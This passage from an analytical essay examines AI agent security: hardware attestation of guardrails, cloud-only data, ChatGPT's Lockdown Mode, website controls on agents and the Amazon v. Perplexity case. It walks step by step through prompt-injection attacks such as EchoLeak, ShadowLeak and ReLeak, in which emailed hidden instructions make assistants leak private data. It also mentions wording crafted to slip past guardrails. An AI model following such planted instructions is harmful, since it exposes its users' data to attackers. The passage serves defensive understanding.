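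Little else would detect the replacement of a model. The substitute model in the tests did its job, so its behavior did not reveal the replacement. However, the computer running the agent takes the measurements itself, so the system cannot detect a false report if that computer is compromised. Nguyen and Husain did not build the hardware protection that would address this, and they ran all the organizations in the simulation as one program.

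Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used protected hardware in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They considered a user who talks to a stranger's agent, such as one that gives financial advice on Telegram. The agent's developer claims to run a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages for unsafe or false content, but the user cannot see whether it runs.

The developer puts the agent and a public guardrail inside an enclave, an area of a computer that hardware isolates from the rest. The hardware measures a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and controls all the agent's inputs and outputs. For each response, the hardware signs that measurement along with a hash of the user's question and the response. The user can compute the expected measurement from the public code, while the agent's instructions stay private.

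Jin and colleagues used remote attestation to verify a guardrail for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud. Verification caught all their attempts to modify the guardrail, the signed report or the response. Running in a secure enclave increased response times by 34% on average, which a person chatting with a bot could tolerate. The enclave also needed a larger server that cost about 18 times as much as a basic one, although both cost less than 20 cents an hour.

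The proof shows only that the guardrail ran. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the content-safety guardrail identified just 54% of unsafe material. A malicious developer can also study the public code and find wording that gets past the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence of safety.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) introduces Omega, which combines attestation with containment. Omega runs agents on cloud servers whose processors and graphics chips keep data hidden from the cloud operator. The user sends a random number and receives a signed report on the hardware and the Omega software. The report also covers an encryption key, so nobody can pass off another machine's report. After checking the report, the user sends the task and a policy. Omega returns the result with another report covering the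 model, the agent, the policy and the user's input.

Five kinds of attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time when an agent using an open-weight OpenAI model ran without policies. Adding policies stopped them all, though stopping one kind depended on the user refusing a request for confirmation. The policies, rather than attestation, blocked the attacks by restricting the files, recipients and actions available to the agent, and Bodea and colleagues had written each policy with its attack in mind. The prototype also ran without the hardware separation meant to protect the policy software from the agents.

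Attestation let the user verify which policy the server enforced. It could also let a customer prove to a bank that their agent needs approval for payments above a certain amount. The bank would have to recognize the small program that enforces the limit, but not the agent or the rest of the computer. This would intrude much less on the owner's choices than certifying the whole device. It would work only if the bank allowed payments only through that program's connection, since a hijacked agent could otherwise log in by another route.

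All of these guarantees depend on the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of enclaves with physical and side-channel attacks.

### The trusted computing dispute

The argument over attestation began around 2002, when an industry alliance that included Microsoft, Intel and IBM promoted security chips for PCs under the name "trusted computing". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued in his widely read *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that the technology would move control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote the rules for approved software. A word processor could encrypt its documents so that only approved programs could open them, which would make it expensive for a business to switch to a rival. Governments and courts could demand that software makers block particular documents.

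Defenders replied that owners could turn the chip off. Anderson agreed but said that programs and services built around it would then stop working or work less well. A GrapheneOS user whose car app has stopped working is in much the same position.

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002). He objected that a computer should obey its owner, and that this design would make it obey software and media companies instead. The chips became standard in PCs, but for years few consumer services used them to refuse anyone, because PCs had too many combinations of firmware, drivers and settings for a service to maintain an approved list. Attestation became common first on phones, which have far fewer combinations because each model runs a small number of official systems. Windows baseline protection avoids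 the problem on PCs by reducing the whole configuration to a single result.

Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, proposed a compromise called owner override in *Trusted Computing* (2003). An owner who was physically present could tell the chip to report a configuration of their choice instead of the real one. If a bank accepted only Internet Explorer, a customer could use another browser and have the chip report Internet Explorer. Malware could not trigger the override because that required pressing a physical button. Attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's consent, but nobody could use it to force the owner to run particular software.

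Supporters of trusted computing replied that an owner override would defeat the purpose of attestation, since a service could no longer trust any report. Whether they were right depends on whom the service is trying to stop. An exam company or a game maker worries about cheating by the owner, so an override would make the check worthless to them. In agent hijacking, the owner is the victim and wants the bank to detect tampering. An override would leave most of that protection in place, because a hijacked agent could not press the button that triggers it. The protection would still fail if a scammer talked the owner into pressing the button, or if a criminal used their own device.

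Google revived the dispute in 2023 with Web Environment Integrity, a proposed web standard that would have let sites request an attestation of the visitor's browser and device. Supporters said it would give websites the kind of information apps already had. According to Pluralistic, sites could have used it to refuse visitors until they turned off their ad blockers, and public anger ended the project. What a site could enforce would have depended on what the attestation contained. Play Integrity's device verdicts, for instance, do not list ad blockers.

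To guard against exclusion, Google's draft suggested that browsers might randomly withhold attestation from a small share of requests. A site that required attestation would then turn away some of its ordinary visitors. Sites could still have used the remaining attestations to estimate how much of their traffic came from bots. The same rule could work for apps, but it would be useless to a bank that wanted to check every login.

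### Whose machine has to pass

The same protocol can protect owners or exclude them. Someone about to send medical records to a cloud-hosted agent has good reason to check the server first, because the operator could otherwise copy the records. In that case the user is the relying party, and the company's server has to pass the check. People can also use attestation to check their own phones for tampering, through GrapheneOS's Auditor app.

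| System | Who sets the standard | Whose machine has to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Play Integrity | Google | The app user's |
| Windows baseline protection | Microsoft | The app user's |
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | The organization that runs the agent | That organization's |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The user, who chooses which guardrails to accept | The agent developer's |
| Omega | The user | The cloud provider's |

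Attestation is easiest to justify when the person whose data or money is at risk sets the standard. A bank can also fairly check a customer's phone, because the bank may have to cover the losses. It should ask for evidence related to those losses, such as recent security updates and a locked bootloader. Requiring Google's certification goes further and excludes some systems that may be safer than the ones it admits.

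Few users will check a server's measurements themselves. They will rely on software to do it, so even when attestation works in the user's favor, the list of approved measurements will likely come from a company or a community of experts. The user can still switch to different checking software without buying a different computer.

### Anonymous attestation and independent verifiers

If a chip signs every report with the same key, services could use that key to track the chip's owner. In 2004, cryptographers found a solution called direct anonymous attestation, which lets a chip prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. Privacy Pass, which Apple uses to let its customers skip some CAPTCHAs, has a similar aim. One party checks the device and issues a token, and the website can verify the token without learning which device received it.

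These methods reduce tracking, but they still exclude people with unapproved devices, who get no token. They can also make fraud harder to trace. If criminals extract the key from one chip and share it, a service that cannot link reports may not notice that thousands of them come from the same key.

Independent verifiers would address the exclusion of alternative operating systems more directly. GrapheneOS asks developers to check Android's hardware attestation themselves instead of using Play Integrity. The attestation contains the fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system, and GrapheneOS publishes the fingerprints for its releases so that developers can add them to an approved list alongside the standard systems. The Swiss financial apps Yuh and Swissquote have done this, which shows that a business handling money can accept an alternative system without giving up attestation.

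Google would still certify the hardware keys and publish the list of revoked ones, but it would no longer decide which operating systems were acceptable. Developers would have to update their own lists as new phones came out, and many would probably prefer to pay or trust someone else to do it.

European Unified Attestation offers an attestation service as an alternative to Google's. According to PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026), GrapheneOS opposes it because a list managed by phone vendors would add another gatekeeper. Companies that sell phones would still decide which systems could run apps. A second list would nonetheless weaken Google's position if apps accepted devices that passed either one, but it would make matters worse if apps required both. A public security standard that any project could meet, with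 several verifiers competing to test for it, would be better.

None of this helps someone who recompiled their own kernel, because no verifier will put a system with one user on its approved list. Pinning might help. The first time a customer uses a device, the bank records the device's hardware key and the fingerprint of whatever operating system it runs, then checks on later visits that neither has changed. The bank would notice if an attacker replaced the system, even though it had never approved the original. It would have to verify the customer's identity carefully at the start, because a criminal could also enroll a device. It would also have no evidence that the original system was safe. An exam company would gain little from pinning, because a student could enroll a computer already set up for cheating.

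## Keeping data and agents in a provider's cloud

A company that doubts a customer's or employee's computer is safe can also keep the data off it. With cloud-only data, the agent works on the provider's servers or through the provider's interface, and the user's device does little more than display the results. For example, someone can ask an assistant about a contract and read the answer on a laptop that never stores the contract.

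Backup and encrypted storage also put data on a provider's servers, but they leave the user in a different position.

| Arrangement | Lasting copy on the user's device | Who can read the provider's copy | Can an agent on the provider's servers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backup | Yes | The user and usually the provider | Usually |
| Encrypted storage with user-held keys | Optional | The user | No, unless the user's device decrypts it first |
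| Cloud-only data | No | The user and the provider | Yes |

A provider that wants to sell an assistant for people's mail and files therefore has a reason to hold the keys itself.

### The security case

If an attacker hijacks a coding agent on a laptop that holds ten years of mail, the agent can read all the mail with ordinary file commands unless something confines it. If the mail is only on a server, the agent finds at most a browser that is logged in to the mailbox.

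How much this helps depends on what the login allows. An agent with a full mailbox session can fetch the same messages through the provider's interface. But the server can limit the session to one folder, end it after an hour or refuse to deliver thousands of messages at once, and nobody can add such limits to a copy that an attacker already has.

The provider can also cut off a hijacked agent centrally and keep a log that the agent cannot edit. If the agent deletes an inbox, the provider can restore an earlier version, though restoring data does not undo a theft or a payment. A PC without a backup lacks this protection, but its owner could get it by keeping a backup that the agent cannot reach.

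### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI applies a similar idea to the assistant itself, with an optional Lockdown Mode that restricts how ChatGPT connects to the web and other services. The company introduced it for organizations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026).

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also limits or turns off images in responses, file downloads, live connections to other services, Deep Research (which writes reports from many web sources) and Agent Mode. Of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, it mainly restricts the agent's ability to send data out, while the agent keeps most of its access to private data and untrusted content.

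OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic, meaning they apply whatever the model outputs. It says they reduce the risk of data theft but does not claim they prevent hijacking. As OpenAI acknowledges, a stored web page can still contain an attacker's instructions, so the assistant could give a false answer. OpenAI recommends the mode for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives, and says most users do not need it.

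OpenAI says it turned some features off entirely because it could not give strong guarantees for them. These include much of what makes ChatGPT an agent.

Even deterministic limits can have flaws. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that Check Point, a security company, found a way around Lockdown Mode through ChatGPT's feature for previewing web pages, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18.

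Users can choose whether to turn on Lockdown Mode, but OpenAI decides what it restricts. Workplace administrators can choose which apps and app actions remain available. For personal accounts, OpenAI describes a single switch in the security settings.

### EchoLeak and the path of the data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good test of the security case, because it is a cloud assistant that works on mail and files in Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal that data by sending one email. They called the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe its path:

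1. The attacker emails an employee. The hidden instructions resemble a normal business request, and Microsoft's filter for injected instructions does not catch them.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot's answer includes a reference to an outside image, and the image's web address contains confidential details.
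4. The employee's app tries to load the image automatically. A Microsoft service that the app trusts passes the request on, and the details reach the attacker's server.

Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so the attacker used Copilot's access to the server instead of breaking into the employee's laptop. The employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, and no confidential file had to be on the laptop.

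Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, so "theft" is too strong if it suggests real victims. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, described the method as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

Moving the mailbox to the cloud changes where each step happens, but the attacker can still complete all of them:

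| Step | Mail and agent on the user's PC | Mail and agent in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the hidden text | In a downloaded message | In a message on the server |
| The agent gathers private data | From local files | From the provider's store, using the user's permissions |
| The data leaves | Through the PC's internet connection | Through the provider's network, or through an answer that the user's app displays |
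| Someone could notice | The user or employer | Sometimes only the provider |

The last row matters because cloud processing can leave the victim without evidence of an attack. In an attack called ShadowLeak, which succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests, researchers sent a Gmail user an email with hidden instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research. The agent collected private data from the inbox and sent it out from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that monitoring software on the user's computer or the employer's network might therefore have recorded nothing.

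A cloud assistant may even make it easier for an attacker to find valuable data. On a PC, a hijacked agent has to find the valuable files, which may be spread across several programs, whereas Copilot already searches mail, chats and documents together because its users want it to.

### Leaks since EchoLeak

Researchers kept finding similar flaws. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) disclosed a route to the internet from the supposedly isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. A malicious prompt could have used it to leak a user's messages and uploaded files. In June, Underhill's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reported an attack that needed only one click. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about itself* (2026) covered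 another attack, which planted false entries in Copilot's long-term memory.

On December 3, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no click. Each began with an email the victim did not need to open. The attacks sent data out through an image address, a link in a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). One route worked even though Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September 17 and November 15, and the researchers knew of no real-world attacks that used them.

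The researchers who found ReLeak had also found EchoLeak, and they concluded that "too little progress has been made", according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). They work for Cato Networks, which sells AI security products and benefits from that conclusion. Still, Microsoft confirmed that the flaws were real by fixing them, more than a year after it had fixed EchoLeak.

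These cases show that hijacked agents can steal data even when it is stored off the user's device. They do not show whether people lose more data with cloud agents or local ones, because researchers found the flaws in tests and there were no known victims. A fair comparison would follow similar users whose agents are equally capable and have equal access to data. It would count losses from hijacked agents, stolen laptops, failed disks and breaches of the provider.

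### One flaw, one repair and many users

By mid-2024, more than 10,000 businesses had integrated Copilot into their work, according to Reddy and Gujral. A flaw in the shared service could therefore expose all of them at once. Aim reported one such flaw, EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. In the meantime, customers who were unaware of the flaw could not respond to it.

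The eventual repair, though, protected every customer without anyone installing an update. On privately owned computers, some people would have postponed the update for months. Whether central control is a benefit or a serious weakness therefore depends on how quickly the provider acts.

Cloud data can also leak without prompt injection. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web address and login credentials planted as bait. Outsiders visited the addresses and used credentials for Amazon's cloud, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos reported evidence that intruders had broken into providers and that companies running models for online marketplaces had accessed prompts without authorization. The study shows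 that such leaks happen, but the size of the experiment does not indicate how often.

### What the provider gains

When only the provider has a copy of the customer's data, the customer needs the provider's permission to do almost anything with it. The provider can decide how long a session lasts, how much an outside program may read, and whether a rival's agent may connect. It can also change its terms after the customer has stored data there, and a customer who refuses the new terms may have to move years of records or lose them.

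There are good security reasons for some of these controls. Every extra agent with access to a mailbox is another agent that an attacker might hijack. But EchoLeak worked against Microsoft's own assistant, so the risk of prompt injection does not by itself justify admitting the provider's agent and refusing everyone else's. A fairer rule would set the same limits for all of them. (Whether the law should require providers to share data with rivals is a separate question.)

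Being able to download all their data lets customers leave a provider, but it also gives a hijacked agent a way to steal everything at once. Lockdown Mode turns off file downloads for this kind of reason. A provider could instead require a fingerprint and a day's delay before a large export, much as Android does before it allows apps from unregistered developers. This would make theft harder while still letting customers leave.

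Losing an account is also more serious when the owner has no local copy of the data. If an attacker hijacks someone's agent and uses it to send thousands of scam messages, the provider has good reason to suspend the account quickly. The owner, also a victim of the attack, then loses access to the mail and files needed to sort out the problem. It would be better to suspend only the agent's access and let the owner keep reading and exporting the data.

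A provider that can read its customers' data may also have to give it to a court or government. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including many that users had chosen to delete. Authorities can seize a personal computer too, but its owner will usually find out and can object. When data is stored only in the cloud, the customer may depend on the provider to tell them about the order or to object to it.

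### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, built this kind of archive. It stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and wanted to sell its assets free of other parties' claims.

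Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." In court, the company argued that the policy already allowed it to transfer their data. A Justice Department official, 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise on the bankruptcy sale. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

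In late November, 42 attorneys general challenged the proposed terms. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). In some of the chats, users discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. The attorneys general said the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honor deletion requests.

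The first bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company created one day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

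Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai says that users' information will move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, characters and chats. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

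Character.AI denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. For someone who wants to continue an old conversation, a transfer is better than a shutdown that deletes everything. Excluding minors also addresses one of the states' main objections. But the announcement says only that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, not whether it must honor deletion requests.

A copy on each user's device would have preserved the chats if the service closed, but it would not have stopped the sale of the company's copy. To prevent that, Character.AI would have needed to delete the chats or store them in a form it could not read. The loss or sale of data could do more harm with a general-purpose agent, whose provider might hold a customer's mail, work documents and passwords.

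### User-held keys and Private Cloud Compute

When users hold the encryption keys, their devices encrypt data before uploading it. The provider then has only unreadable files to sell in bankruptcy or hand over to a court. A user who loses the key, however, may lose the data permanently.

Encryption of this kind does not stop attackers from hijacking an agent. An agent has to read a document to summarize it, so the user's device must decrypt the document first. If the agent runs on that device, an attacker who hijacks the agent can reach whatever the device has decrypted for it. User-held keys therefore protect people mainly from the provider, and users still need containment to protect them from a hijacked agent.

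Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is a compromise for AI tasks too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only approved servers can read it, and uses remote attestation to check that those servers run software listed in a public log. Apple says that the servers use the data only to answer the request and do not keep it afterwards, and that its staff cannot read it. Outside researchers can inspect the published software.

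If the design works as Apple describes, it leaves Apple with no archive of requests that it could sell or disclose, which is a major improvement on a service that keeps every conversation. The design does not protect data that the user stores elsewhere in the cloud, and a malicious email included in a request could still influence the model. Apple makes the phone, the servers and the software, so customers can check which software Apple runs but cannot choose different software. Omega, the research system in which users send their own policy to an attested server, gives them more control.

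### Open-weight models on the user's own hardware

People can avoid the AI provider altogether by using an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. Until recently, this meant accepting a much weaker agent. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index.

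| Model on December 3, 2026 | Score | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the closed leader | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the US open-weight leader | 323 | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. That gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Using a different index, the research organization Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. Both measures leave out stronger models that companies have not released.

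For many everyday jobs, a few months' delay matters little. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar gap in the length of tasks that models can complete, and says either kind of model can handle tasks of less than eight hours. Sorting an inbox or filling in a form takes much less time.

Hardware is the greater obstacle. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series as the current leader, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Even if each parameter took only half a byte, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than forty times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Most people would have to use a smaller, weaker model or rent a server. The company hosting a rented server might read their data, though customers can at least move the same model to another host.

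A local model can also be hijacked, so its owner would still need a container and limits on outgoing messages. Neither Raschka's index nor Epoch AI's measures resistance to hijacking. One practical compromise is to divide the work as CaMeL does, with a small local model reading the mail and a stronger cloud model planning the task, so the owner does not need to run a leading model. But the agent still has to log in to other companies' websites to book a trip or pay a bill, and those companies can refuse it access.

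## How operating systems and websites decide which agents may act

An online shop can refuse an agent even when the agent's software is lawful, its user has a valid account and the user's computer would pass attestation. The agent first needs an identity, either its own or its user's. The shop then has to distinguish the agent's requests from a person's. Finally, the shop applies a policy that admits the agent, limits it (for example, to browsing without buying) or blocks it.

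Employers can manage these steps fairly easily because they run the computers and can give each agent its own account. A consumer's agent, however, usually acts under its user's identity. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that a browser with a built-in agent can share the user's passwords and cookies (the data that keep a person logged in) with the agent and press the same buttons a person would. The AI model usually runs on the vendor's servers, but it does not need to see the password because the browser supplies the login. The website then treats the agent more or less as it would treat the user.

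Approval can reduce the damage a hijacked agent does, although, like developer verification and attestation, it does not detect hijacking. A shop or employer can examine an agent's design before admitting it, give agents a lower spending limit than people, or suspend one product while its maker fixes a flaw.

### Microsoft's controls for workplaces

On November 17, 2026, Microsoft announced tools that help administrators find AI agents on employees' Windows PCs. According to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), the tools recognize 60 types of local agents, soon to be 65, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot. Administrators can use Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, to restrict agents they have not approved. They can protect approved agents with Microsoft Execution Containers, the company's sandboxes.

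Claude Code and Codex are legitimate products from well-known companies, so they would pass a check on their developers. An employer may still have good reason to restrict them. A coding agent can often read whatever the employee can read, including customer records, and it usually sends part of what it reads to an outside AI company. The employer is responsible for those records and would bear much of the cost of a leak.

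Employers use these controls to exercise authority over their own machines. *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) likewise describes them as governance for enterprises. An organization's administrator applies them, and they give Microsoft no veto over the agents on a PC that its owner manages. Apple's restriction on iPhone apps that generate code is the closest current example of a platform provider's authority over personal devices, since it applies no matter who owns the phone.

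Microsoft chooses the 60 types of agent that the tool recognizes. A script that an employee wrote last week is unlikely to be among them, so an employer that blocks only listed agents would miss it. To catch it, the employer would have to allow only approved software, which would also block harmless scripts. If Microsoft ever offered that stricter policy as a default on home PCs, it would have much more power over agents than it has now.

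### How a website recognizes an agent

A browser normally names itself in the User-Agent header, a line of text that it sends with each request. Any program can send any text there, and browsers have long imitated one another. Educated Guesswork points out that Chrome's header also contains the names of Mozilla and Safari, because many sites withhold features from browsers they do not recognize. Vivaldi and Brave mostly send Chrome's header for the same reason. An agent can identify itself in the header, but a site cannot use the header alone to distinguish that agent from an impostor sending the same name.

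Websites also look at network addresses and at behavior, such as how fast a visitor clicks. These clues work poorly for an agent in the user's own browser, because the agent shares the user's home network address and can click more slowly.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces the claimed name with a cryptographic signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed location on its own website.
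2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
3. The site, or a security company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site looks up the operator and applies its policy.

A site that receives the signature cannot use it to impersonate the agent elsewhere, because the signature names one destination and soon expires. OpenAI adopted this method for ChatGPT's agent in 2025. The signature shows which operator vouches for the request, but not what the user asked for.

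The method suits agents that run on their operator's servers, where the private key can stay secret. If a company put the same key in every copy of a browser, someone would soon extract it. The company could give each copy its own key, but shops could then use those keys to track individual customers.

Web Bot Auth has no central list of acceptable signers. Anyone with a website can publish a key, and each site can decide whom to trust. Few site owners will investigate hundreds of agents, so most will probably rely on the companies that already filter their traffic. Cloudflare, which helped design the standard and protects a large share of websites, has kept a list of signed agents since 2025. Amazon's cloud business also checks these signatures for its customers. Site owners can override these companies' defaults, but thousands of unrelated sites could still refuse an agent that is missing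 from a widely used list.

### How Amazon and Perplexity came to court

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser began with a different product, through which Perplexity was placing customers' orders in November 2024 using a few Amazon accounts that it managed. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon objected that this broke Prime's terms and could make returns difficult. According to Amazon, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies reached an agreement.

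In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent working inside customers' accounts with a User-Agent header that identified it as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that bypassed it, according to the complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

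Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying" and a danger to user choice.

### The security and competition arguments

Amazon pointed to published demonstrations in which prompt injection made the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser steal data. It also objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon said its store could not manage these risks because Comet hid its agent.

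An attacker could plant instructions in an Amazon product photo or on another website and make the agent buy goods for the attacker or post fake reviews. Educated Guesswork suggests that a browser could limit attacks from other websites by keeping each site's content in a separate model context. Attacks planted on Amazon are harder to prevent because the agent has to read Amazon's pages to shop there.

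Educated Guesswork still doubts that this risk explains the lawsuit, since ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage and card fraud is already common. The comparison with browser flaws is only partly convincing, because an attacker would hardly waste a valuable browser exploit on stealing an iPad, as Educated Guesswork acknowledges, but prompt injection could be cheap enough to use against ordinary shoppers.

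The risk is a better argument for identifying agents than for excluding them. If Amazon knew that an agent had placed an order, it could ask the customer to confirm a new delivery address. But Amazon also wants identification so that it can restrict agents that make shopping on its site worse. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the header Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon identify and block Perplexity's agent. Agent makers have little reason to identify their agents if sites will then block them.

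Amazon's complaint about the shopping experience is that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option and does not offer to add an item to an existing delivery. Those are real disadvantages, but they have nothing to do with security, and a customer who prefers Comet can weigh them. Amazon also earns money from sponsored products, which an agent can ignore. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" customers with ads. *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Amazon had already told the trial judge that its own shopping agent was different and that the comparison was a distraction.

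### The rulings

In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent in its Comet browser out of password-protected parts of Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held that a platform could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026).

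The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order within days. Mozilla and others joined the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity.

On August 4, the appeals court lifted the order. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges read "access" as entering the computer system itself and found that the user had done that with the agent's help. They called the agent "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried about exposing ordinary users of agents to criminal liability, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

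The distinction between user and toolmaker is less clear technically. Comet's agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the store, according to the opinion (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026)). Amazon argued that the agent stops working without that connection, so the user could not be acting alone. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, and Amazon would presumably still object. But a vendor could also send commands to the browser that had nothing to do with the user's request. Who directs the agent therefore seems a better test than where the model runs.

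The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" in these laws and to the evidence before them. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

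### Muse and the amended complaint

When Perplexity won its appeal, the court lifted the order against it but did not require Amazon to serve anyone's agent. On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted.

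According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, collects account data and bypasses the store's personalized recommendations. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Secure storage would protect the passwords, but a hijacked agent could still use them to place an order.

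Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need the cooperation of the restaurants they order from. The comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 service, which bought goods through its own accounts, but it fits Comet less well because Comet uses the customer's own Amazon account, as a human assistant might.

In the latest reported stage of the case, Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The judges tied their August ruling to the earlier evidence about how Comet works, so the ruling may carry less weight if Amazon can show that this evidence was wrong.

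A win on contract grounds could affect more than agents. Educated Guesswork warns that if a site's terms can dictate which software its visitors use, they could also forbid ad blockers. Its author, who helped write Mozilla's statement of principles on user control, sympathizes with Perplexity, but the argument does not depend on that sympathy. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's analysis, says that sites need the power to repel hostile traffic but tend to claim more power than they need, and that few people could check the terms of every site they visit.

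### A model of delegation rights

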